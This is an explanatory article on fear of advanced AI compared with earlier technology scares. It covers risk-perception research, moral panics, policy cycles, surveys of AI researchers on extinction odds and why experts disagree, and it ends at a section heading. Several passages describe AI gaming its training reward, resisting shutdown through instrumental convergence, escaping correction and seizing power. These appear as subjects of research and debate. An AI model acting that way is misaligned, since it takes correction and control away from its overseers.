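# Fear of advanced AI among researchers and the public, compared with earlier technology scares

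## What people fear about AI and how scares are studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people had assumed required human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs, or planning and carrying out a task. A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many AI researchers, including some at those companies, say the technology could do grave harm. Most Americans polled say it worries them, and governments have begun to write rules for it.

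Physicists warned about the atomic bomb, biologists about genetic engineering, trade unions about automation, and programmers about computers that would misread the year 2000. Some of these dangers were real, some were not, and in a few cases historians still argue over whether people averted a disaster or imagined one. A technology scare is a period of widespread alarm about a technology, whether or not the alarm later proved justified. Comparing the AI scare with earlier ones is useful because most of those are over, so we can look up what the warnings led to. But the comparison quickly goes wrong if "fear of AI" stands for several fears at once.

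### The fears behind the word "anxiety"

Job loss is the most familiar of these fears. An employer buys a system that does the work of a translator or a junior programmer, and the employee loses the job or keeps it at lower pay. The harm comes from the system working as advertised.

Misuse involves someone with bad intentions, such as a fraudster who clones a voice, an intruder who has a model write attack code, or, at the extreme, a group that gets help making a pathogen. Even without bad intentions, AI may harm children and make it harder to know what is true. A lonely teenager may come to confide in a chatbot and follow its bad advice. Easily fabricated pictures and recordings may leave voters unable to tell what happened, or ready to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

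Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct them. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the model can learn to score well in ways they did not intend. As long as people can notice the fault and retrain the model, this is an engineering problem. The worry is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, because people would have to correct a system that plans better than they do.

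People often confuse loss of control with extinction, but the two overlap only partly. A system could escape correction and do limited damage, as computer worms have done. A few people could also use an obedient system to design a disease that kills everyone. Existential risk covers both human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so a loss of control could be existential even if nobody died of it.

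Different people hold these fears. An illustrator who no longer gets commissions may see talk of extinction as a kind of advertising by AI companies, while a researcher who works on loss of control may think a rich society can handle unemployment with money. The fears also call for different laws. Retraining and wage insurance help with job loss but not with pathogens, for which the obvious measures are limits on what a model will explain and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Age limits and design rules protect children. Loss of control calls for tests before release and for someone with the authority to halt a training run. Extinction, on most accounts, calls for agreement between states, because if one country stops alone, the others can carry on.

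A remedy for one fear about AI can worsen another. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) lets small firms and poorer countries share in the gains, but can no longer take the model back from criminals. A single survey question about "concern" therefore groups together people who want incompatible things, and a legislator cannot infer support for a particular bill from the total.

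Surveys can measure different fears about AI separately. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), researchers asked participants to rate their concern about each of twelve areas of AI risk from 1 to 5. They then described ten applications, including hiring platforms, medical diagnosis and public surveillance, and asked how risky each one seemed and how willing participants were to adopt it. The questions about applications are a useful check on the ratings, because someone can be very concerned about "ethical implications" and still accept surveillance cameras in public places.

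### Dread risk and unknown risk

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person a day is equal to one that kills a thousand people at once every thousand days. Most people do not treat the two as equal, and in the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon set out to measure what other factors affect how people judge risk.

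Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered how voluntary the risk is, how immediately it kills, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well science understands it, how far skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people think about it calmly or with dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the exercise with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

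Averaging the answers gives a table of 30 rows and nine columns, or 270 numbers, and many of the columns carry much the same information. In the 2013 data, hazards that science understood poorly were also the ones that exposed people understood poorly (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Dreaded hazards tended to be the fatal ones (0.75) and the ones that kill many people together (0.68). Between dread and newness there was hardly any connection. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few quantities behind many correlated ones, exploits this pattern. It looks for two scores per hazard, D and U, that reproduce the standardized ratings as closely as possible:

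rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* ≈ *a*ⱼ × *D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ × *U*ᵢ

Each scale has its own weights *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every hazard, and each hazard has its own *D* and *U*. Describing each hazard by *D* and *U* alone reduces the 270 numbers to 60, which fit on a flat map. Many pairs of axes would fit equally well, so the researchers rotate the axes until each scale depends heavily on one of them and little on the other. They then name each axis after the scales that depend heavily on it. Dread risk is the degree to which people feel a hazard to be catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Unknown risk is the degree to which they feel it to be new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic (1987) made this pair standard in a widely read article in *Science*.

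Four of the 30 items, with average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber, show why one dimension would not be enough:

| | Dread | Kills many at once | Harm is delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 4.39 | 3.59 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| Food coloring | 2.06 | 2.56 | 5.65 | 5.04 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 2.22 |

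People dread air crashes but feel they understand them, whereas they have little dread of food coloring but feel they don't understand it. Nuclear power rates high on dread and well above bicycles on both measures of the unknown, and the Oregon group had found it more extreme still. In *Rating the Risks*, another study by the group, it scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Experts' risk ratings in that study closely followed the number of deaths a year, but lay ratings followed it only moderately. Lay ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the deaths people imagined in normal and disastrous years. Almost 40 percent of respondents thought a disastrous year for nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people.

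Most of the results have held up well. Over 35 years, people's ranking of the 30 risks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors appeared, although involuntariness contributed more to dread than before. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link between perceived risk and the reduction people wanted. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet the average participant judged their current level about acceptable, while those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be nearly eight times safer. The sample was small, and an average can hide strong disagreement, because answers from people who want much tighter gun control and people who want much looser control cancel out. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer a demand for regulation directly from a measure of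 fear.

Researchers have since applied the method to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it to study what the public expects of the technology, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public's ratings with those of academic AI experts. The scales may explain why the fears in the last section feel so different from one another. Job loss is a familiar risk that affects people one at a time. Extinction would be catastrophic by definition, involuntary for nearly everyone, unprecedented, and openly disputed among scientists, so one would expect it to fall in the far corner of the map. A hazard's position there reflects how people perceive it and is not evidence of how probable it is.

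### Social amplification of risk

Ratings like these are taken at one point in time, so they don't explain why alarm about a hazard grows in one month and not in another. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a framework for explaining this. It compares information about a risk to a signal that passes through a chain of "stations", which include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, and friends and neighbors. Each station strengthens some parts of the signal, weakens others and sends on a new message. The signal grows when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it in public, when somebody dramatizes it, and when it evokes a familiar image, as nuclear energy evokes a mushroom cloud.

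Society's response then has further effects, which the paper compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In one example, Switzerland found bacteria in Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, recalled 200 tons of it and ordered it incinerated. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but total worldwide consumption fell by more than 25 percent, and they lost business even though the contamination was not in their cheese.

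The public can also underreact to a danger, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers in which the public took little interest. A framework that covers both amplification and attenuation fits nearly any history after the fact, and Kasperson and colleagues described theirs as a fledgling one that might or might not turn out to predict anything. Calling a fear amplified also requires knowing roughly how large the danger is, and for that they looked to technical experts. Experts on AI disagree enormously about the risk of losing control of it, and several of the most alarmed people are themselves experts, so there is no agreed estimate of the danger against which to compare public fear.

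### Moral panic, and what the term assumes

The same problem is worse with moral panic, which sociologists define as a surge of public alarm judged out of proportion to the threat. Stanley Cohen set out the classic version of the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, after disturbances at seaside towns in the 1960s. The press stereotyped the youths, editors, bishops and politicians denounced them, and experts offered diagnoses, but the matter then faded. Cohen called such targets "folk devils".

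Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (1994) turned the idea into a checklist of five criteria:

- concern: some conduct or event causes anxiety;
- hostility: people cast those responsible as folk devils;
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified;
- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat from it;
- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can subside as fast.

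Garland (2008) argues in *On the concept of moral panic* that the list leaves out two parts of Cohen's account: the moral soul-searching and the sense that the trouble is a symptom of something larger. The reaction to a string of teenage killings in London in 2007 showed both. A politician said Britain needed to be "recivilized" and also brought up obesity, binge drinking and asthma, although police figures showed that murders and gun crime were falling.

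Those police figures make disproportionality a usable test in the London case, but critics of the concept say such evidence is usually missing. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), concludes that nobody can judge due proportion scientifically. Garland observes that the extent of a social problem is itself open to dispute and collective negotiation, though he adds that in some cases the evidence is solid enough for broad agreement. By contrast, *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* argues that researchers can examine exaggeration empirically, and Goode, in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, defends the concept using the example of the 1960s alarm over LSD. Goode thinks critics wrongly expect a moral panic to look like people trapped in a burning building.

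The defenders seem right wherever the harm can be counted. Economists can count jobs lost to AI and police forces can count frauds committed with it, so a claim that the public exaggerates either one can be checked. Extinctions cannot be counted, and the two sides disagree about whether the fear of losing control of AI is out of proportion, so calling that fear a moral panic assumes the answer. Orben's cycle of technology panics, which concerns children and new media, raises a related question about the older scares. The term "technology scare" leaves open whether a fear is out of proportion. It also leaves open whether an alarm that came to nothing was a false alarm, meaning a warning about a danger that was never real, because people may have acted in time.

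### From alarm to law

Political scientists have three explanations for why some scares lead to new rules and many others don't, and an oil spill illustrates two of them well.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that put a problem on the political agenda. They are fairly rare, and they cause or threaten harm to a particular place or group. Birkland stressed that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time, so people who would rather keep the subject quiet have no chance to act first. For example, on March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls.

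Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that a small accident at a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come, while a train wreck that kills many may cause little stir outside the victims' families because people think they understand trains. Gradual harms, such as unemployment that spreads office by office, are less likely to cause uproar because there is no single event for people to react to.

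Public alarm set off by an event does not last long. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage issue-attention cycle, using the environment as his main example. In the pre-problem stage, the condition may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who also feel euphoric confidence that the country can soon solve the problem. Next, people realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, though interest occasionally revives.

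Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself or no longer exciting. Some fears about AI fit this description closely, especially job loss. Extinction fits it poorly because it would hurt everyone, but it hurts no one now, which may affect people's attention in the same way as hurting only a minority.

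For law, the most important part of Downs's theory is his remark about the last stage, that agencies and programs a government creates at the height of interest almost always survive the loss of it. His example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty, turned out to be a poor one. Congress replaced the office within three years of his writing and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of its programs, such as Head Start, continued elsewhere. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the general claim on 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves that peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. In the policy areas where they could compare the two sides of a peak, organizational activity was on average 66 percent higher after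 the peak decade than before it. The later activity often consisted of replacing one body with another, as happened to the poverty office. The measure is rough, since an agency can exist and do little, but it supports the view that government shrinks less than public attention does after a peak.

Neither a focusing event nor a wave of attention explains why a particular bill passes. Early theories described policy as moving through a fixed series of stages. *A New Recipe for Mixing Stages, Cycles, Soups and Streams* credits Garry Brewer with describing policy as a continuing cycle, on the ground that most policies do not develop in a straight line from birth to death. John Kingdon dropped the fixed order altogether in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three things that develop more or less independently: problems that officials have noticed; proposals that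 specialists have been working on, often for years and often for a different problem; and the political situation, meaning elections, the public mood and the balance of organized interests. A law becomes possible when all three meet. These openings are short, and only someone with a proposal ready can use one.

The oil spill fits this pattern. Congress had considered bills on spill liability since the mid-1970s, but they had stalled, largely over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The *Exxon Valdez* made the problem impossible to ignore and opposition embarrassing, but the ideas about liability were already in the existing proposals. Without those proposals, Congress might have spent the seventeen months it took to pass the law working out what to propose, and if Downs is right, the public would have turned its attention elsewhere by then.

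### Five questions for every case

Taken together, these accounts suggest five questions that one can put to any technology scare, AI included.

The first question to ask about a scare is who raised the alarm. A warning from the people who build a technology, made against their own interest, should be weighed differently from one by a rival or a newspaper, though insiders have interests too. The second is what event, if any, spread the alarm, since some scares grew out of an accident and others out of an argument alone. The third is who resisted restriction, which helps identify who faced the costs in Downs's third stage and who lobbied for them. The fourth is what rule followed and how soon. It might be a statute, a treaty, a moratorium (an agreed or ordered temporary halt), or self-regulation, in which a profession or industry sets and enforces its own rules. The fifth is whether the rule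 outlasted the fear.

Fishermen in Prince William Sound had warned about tankers since the early 1970s, and alarm spread when a tanker ran aground there and spilled oil. Oil and shipping companies opposed requiring double hulls on tankers, but seventeen months after the spill Congress enacted a law requiring them. The rule is still in force, though few Americans now worry about tankers.

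## What AI researchers believe about the danger

Three founders of computing warned about advanced AI when little AI existed. In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in, so they should make sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that each machine would then design a better one, causing an "intelligence explosion". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces Good's idea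 forward to a company named Recursive, whose business is building AI that improves itself.

The warnings persuaded few colleagues. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from its own games, replied to Wiener in *Science* within months that a machine has no will and does only what people have told it to do. This was easy to believe for fifty years because machines kept falling short of researchers' predictions. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Funders cut their support when such promises failed, first in the 1970s and again around 1990, and researchers who had lived through the cuts learned to distrust both hopes and fears about superhuman machines. Turing, Wiener and Good also hadn't left an experiment that anyone could run.

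Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were worried about superintelligence while others ignored the subject or took it for science fiction (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average, assuming human-level machines arrive. Another, the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, put it at 8 percent.

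### Asking for a probability

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016 it surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21 percent. A second survey in 2022 drew 738 replies (17 percent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

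Nearly every participant answered two questions about disaster. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100 percentage points among outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median share for the worst outcome was 5 percent in all three rounds. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023.

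The other question, which made no such assumption, was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The median answer was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, and newspapers could report either one as what researchers believe. To see how the gap arises, suppose ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.3, and almost half of it comes from the answer of 80 percent. Without that answer, the mean falls to about 9 and the median stays at 5. Four of the ten answers are 10 percent or more, which is close to the real share of 41 percent. So "the typical researcher says 5 percent" and "two in five researchers say at least 10 percent" can describe the same set of answers.

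AI Impacts gave that question in three versions, each to a different random group. One version asked about human inability to control AI systems as the cause of the catastrophe, and another added a limit of 100 years:

| Catastrophe in question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

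The second row shows that people who considered only a catastrophe from lost control gave higher estimates than those who considered any catastrophe from AI, even though the first cannot be likelier than the second, which includes it. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. Apparently, naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, which leads people to give higher estimates.

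Forecasts of dates varied far more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

The most extreme result of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Its researchers asked college graduates for the chance of an AI catastrophe in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5 percent and one in 20 million. AI Impacts'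 *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who really means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. AI researchers also work with probabilities for a living, so the format may affect them less. Still, nobody has offered a reason to think that the percentage format captures people's true beliefs and the "1 in X" format distorts them.

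In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is right, but people can still use the figures to express how worried they are more precisely than with a word like "fairly", even if the figures look more precise than they are. AI Impacts claims little more for its own results. The surveys do show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to what people used to say.

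### Asking for a worry

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities treated them as prophets. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk got 3.4 percent. The paper concludes that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology and that talk of extinction comes from a few powerful voices.

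When AI researchers are asked an open question about their top worry, their answers show which issue stands out most to them, but not how likely they think other dangers are. A researcher can put a 5 percent chance on extinction and still name fake videos, because fake videos are already here. Such answers therefore do not refute the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which has the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, and 86 percent of participants said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

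The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They used separate categories for keeping AI under human control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and the gradual disempowerment of people (1.0). A single "loss of control" category combining all of these with existential risk would reach up to 12 percent and rank first, but almost nine in ten researchers would still have named something else.

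In the London survey, about 87 percent of researchers said the benefits of AI outweigh or match the risks, and 9 percent said the risks are greater. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, gives a more mixed picture because it let people rate risks and benefits separately. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. A question about the overall balance doesn't reveal how much these people fear AI, because their hopes for it are greater.

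### Who gets the invitation, and who replies

Who is asked affects the answer more than any of the wordings AI Impacts tried. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists on various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, estimated the chance of several disasters and debated their estimates for months. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before a talk.

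| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

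The rows differ in the questions asked as well as the respondents. The tournament counted only near-total extinction, while the others also counted outcomes in which humans survive but are left powerless. The summit question did not mention AI, so its median of 25 percent also covers nuclear war and engineered disease, though most of the written comments were about AI. These differences are unlikely to explain the more than hundredfold gap between the top and bottom rows. The choice of respondents also matters, because people who give up an evening to hear about extinction from AI, or devote a career to preventing it, have mostly decided already that it is likely. For the same reason, the summit figure is poor evidence of how large the danger is, though it is good evidence of what the movement's leaders think. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and on average they wanted slightly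 less of the field's effort to go to preventing AI from seizing power on its own, and much more to preventing people from using AI to seize it.

Surveys that invite a whole profession avoid that problem, but most of the people invited do not reply. Suppose 150 of 1,000 invited researchers answer, and half of those, 75 people, put the risk at 5 percent or more. From these answers alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5 percent, if none of the other 850 agrees, to 92.5 percent, if all of them do. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

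Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, so it looked for signs that those who did were unrepresentative. The invitation offered payment and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. The most useful check was to look at respondents who said they had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. They had no reason to take part as campaigners, and their median estimate of the extinction risk was also 5 percent.

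This doesn't rule out bias, but it makes a huge bias hard to believe. If the 850 who didn't reply were only half as likely as those who did to say 5 percent or more, the share for the whole profession would be about 29 percent, which is well below half but still a lot of researchers.

AI Impacts criticizes the London survey for a response rate of 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the same survey. Both figures are correct, because the first counts the 4,260 responses analyzed and the second counts all 7,595 surveys started. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15 percent of the people invited started and 14 percent finished, compared with about 5 percent who finished in London. The London finding that 3.4 percent named existential risk is based on written answers from fewer than 4 percent of the people invited.

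Some critics object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich says that many questions take the "AI-doomer" point of view, that some require people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, and that few respondents do a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also pointed to funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and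 has come to regard AI as one of the gravest dangers.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that extinction deserves at least one survey even if other risks deserve surveys too. AI Impacts adds in its FAQ that it had no trouble finding money and so had little reason to please a funder. Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption applies to only one of the two disaster questions. The other covers "future AI advances" of any kind, and its medians were 5 and 10 percent, so the assumption doesn't explain the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. The phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines two outcomes, and people may think one is much more likely than the other. AI Impacts concedes that some participants probably had the second in mind, and that a headline about wiping out humanity can therefore be misleading.

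### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the reasons behind experts' estimates of the risk. "P(doom)" is industry slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers.

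The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people control. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and they want AGI sooner. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent, closer to a new species than to new software, and expects it to develop drives toward self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.9 on the statement about turning AIs off, and safety researchers averaged 1.3. There was broader agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77 percent endorsed, even though 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks.

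Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Some 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the argument that an AI system with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with the goal. Field infers that better explanation would help. It might, but people who already find a danger plausible may also be more likely to read about it. The roughly ten safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship program, where people are expected to know the vocabulary.

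In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. Eight weeks of reading and debate barely narrowed the gap between them, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments was not its main cause. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which they gave roughly 40 and 30 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, as the sceptics thought that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to react.

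Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for that view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from using it, and argue that use spreads only as fast as organizations and laws change. With electricity, for example, owners took decades to reorganize their factories around the new motors. They also argue that firms don't hand important decisions to a system that has failed at small ones, so a badly behaved AI would lose people's trust long before it gained much power. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of failure and avoid drastic measures against a speculative one, especially measures that leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

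Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagrees with both of them about this danger and puts the risk near zero for another reason. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from evolution as a social animal and has nothing to do with intelligence, so engineers can build very capable machines that pursue only the goals their designers specify. He also thinks today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent similarly thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

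LeCun's argument about motives conflicts with instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine would seek power as a means to its goals, even without an evolved desire for it. The argument from slow adoption is stronger because it does not depend on what machines want, but it does not cover an AI company that hands its own research to AI systems, which needs no customer to adopt them and no regulator to approve. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The two camps most need evidence on whether Good's loop would run fast or stall for lack of computer chips and experiments.

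### How the worry reached the companies

In the 2000s, people who worried about superintelligence were mostly outside university AI departments. They gathered around a small institute in California that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, around online forums, and around Bostrom's group at Oxford. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how such overlapping groups, including effective altruists, grew into one community. It ran web forums, gave graduates career advice, forecast AI progress, wrote research papers and offered prizes, and each activity brought people and credibility to the others. Members then took jobs throughout the technology industry, in universities and in policy organizations.

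Some founders of leading AI companies worried about the danger from the start. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and the following year called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic.

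Insiders who came to the subject through the same forums and career advisers did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement deserves less weight. But their shared background cannot account for all of the concern, because AI Impacts got a median estimate of 5 percent from researchers who had hardly thought about the matter, and at least 5 percent in both universities and industry. The university result is also evidence against the suspicion that the fear is a sales pitch, since most professors have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writes by contrast that many executives and senior researchers express the fear freely in private but tone it down for the press, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

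People who build AI that they think might kill everyone usually justify it by saying that someone else will build it anyway. Suppose a careful company believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it reaches superintelligence first and 15 percent if a careless rival does. By staying in the race and winning, the company cuts the risk by a third, so its founders can regard the dangerous work as a duty. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is common. Its weakness is that it treats the rival's behavior as fixed. If the careful company's entry makes everyone hurry and cut corners, the risk might be 20 percent whoever wins, and the world would have been safer had the company stayed out. Every competitor can make the same calculation about the others and sincerely see itself as the careful one.

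By 2026 many AI researchers described the race to build advanced AI as a trap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. It also reports that company leaders want governments or rivals to impose a restraint they feel unable to adopt alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made the same complaint about competitive pressure.

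Researchers also have less strategic motives. The London survey found that most expect great benefits, and someone who hopes that AI will cure diseases may accept a risk of disaster that would be intolerable for a new kind of phone. Frontier companies also pay extremely well. Curiosity is another motive. When Bostrom asked in 2015 why anyone would continue with research they feared, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". People for whom none of this outweighs the danger resign or never apply, so those who remain are, on average, more willing to accept it.

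Support among researchers for slowing AI progress seems to have grown. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The surveys asked different questions, and wording and participant selection can affect the results, so the difference between their percentages is not a reliable measure of how much opinion changed.

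### Researchers' fears for their own work

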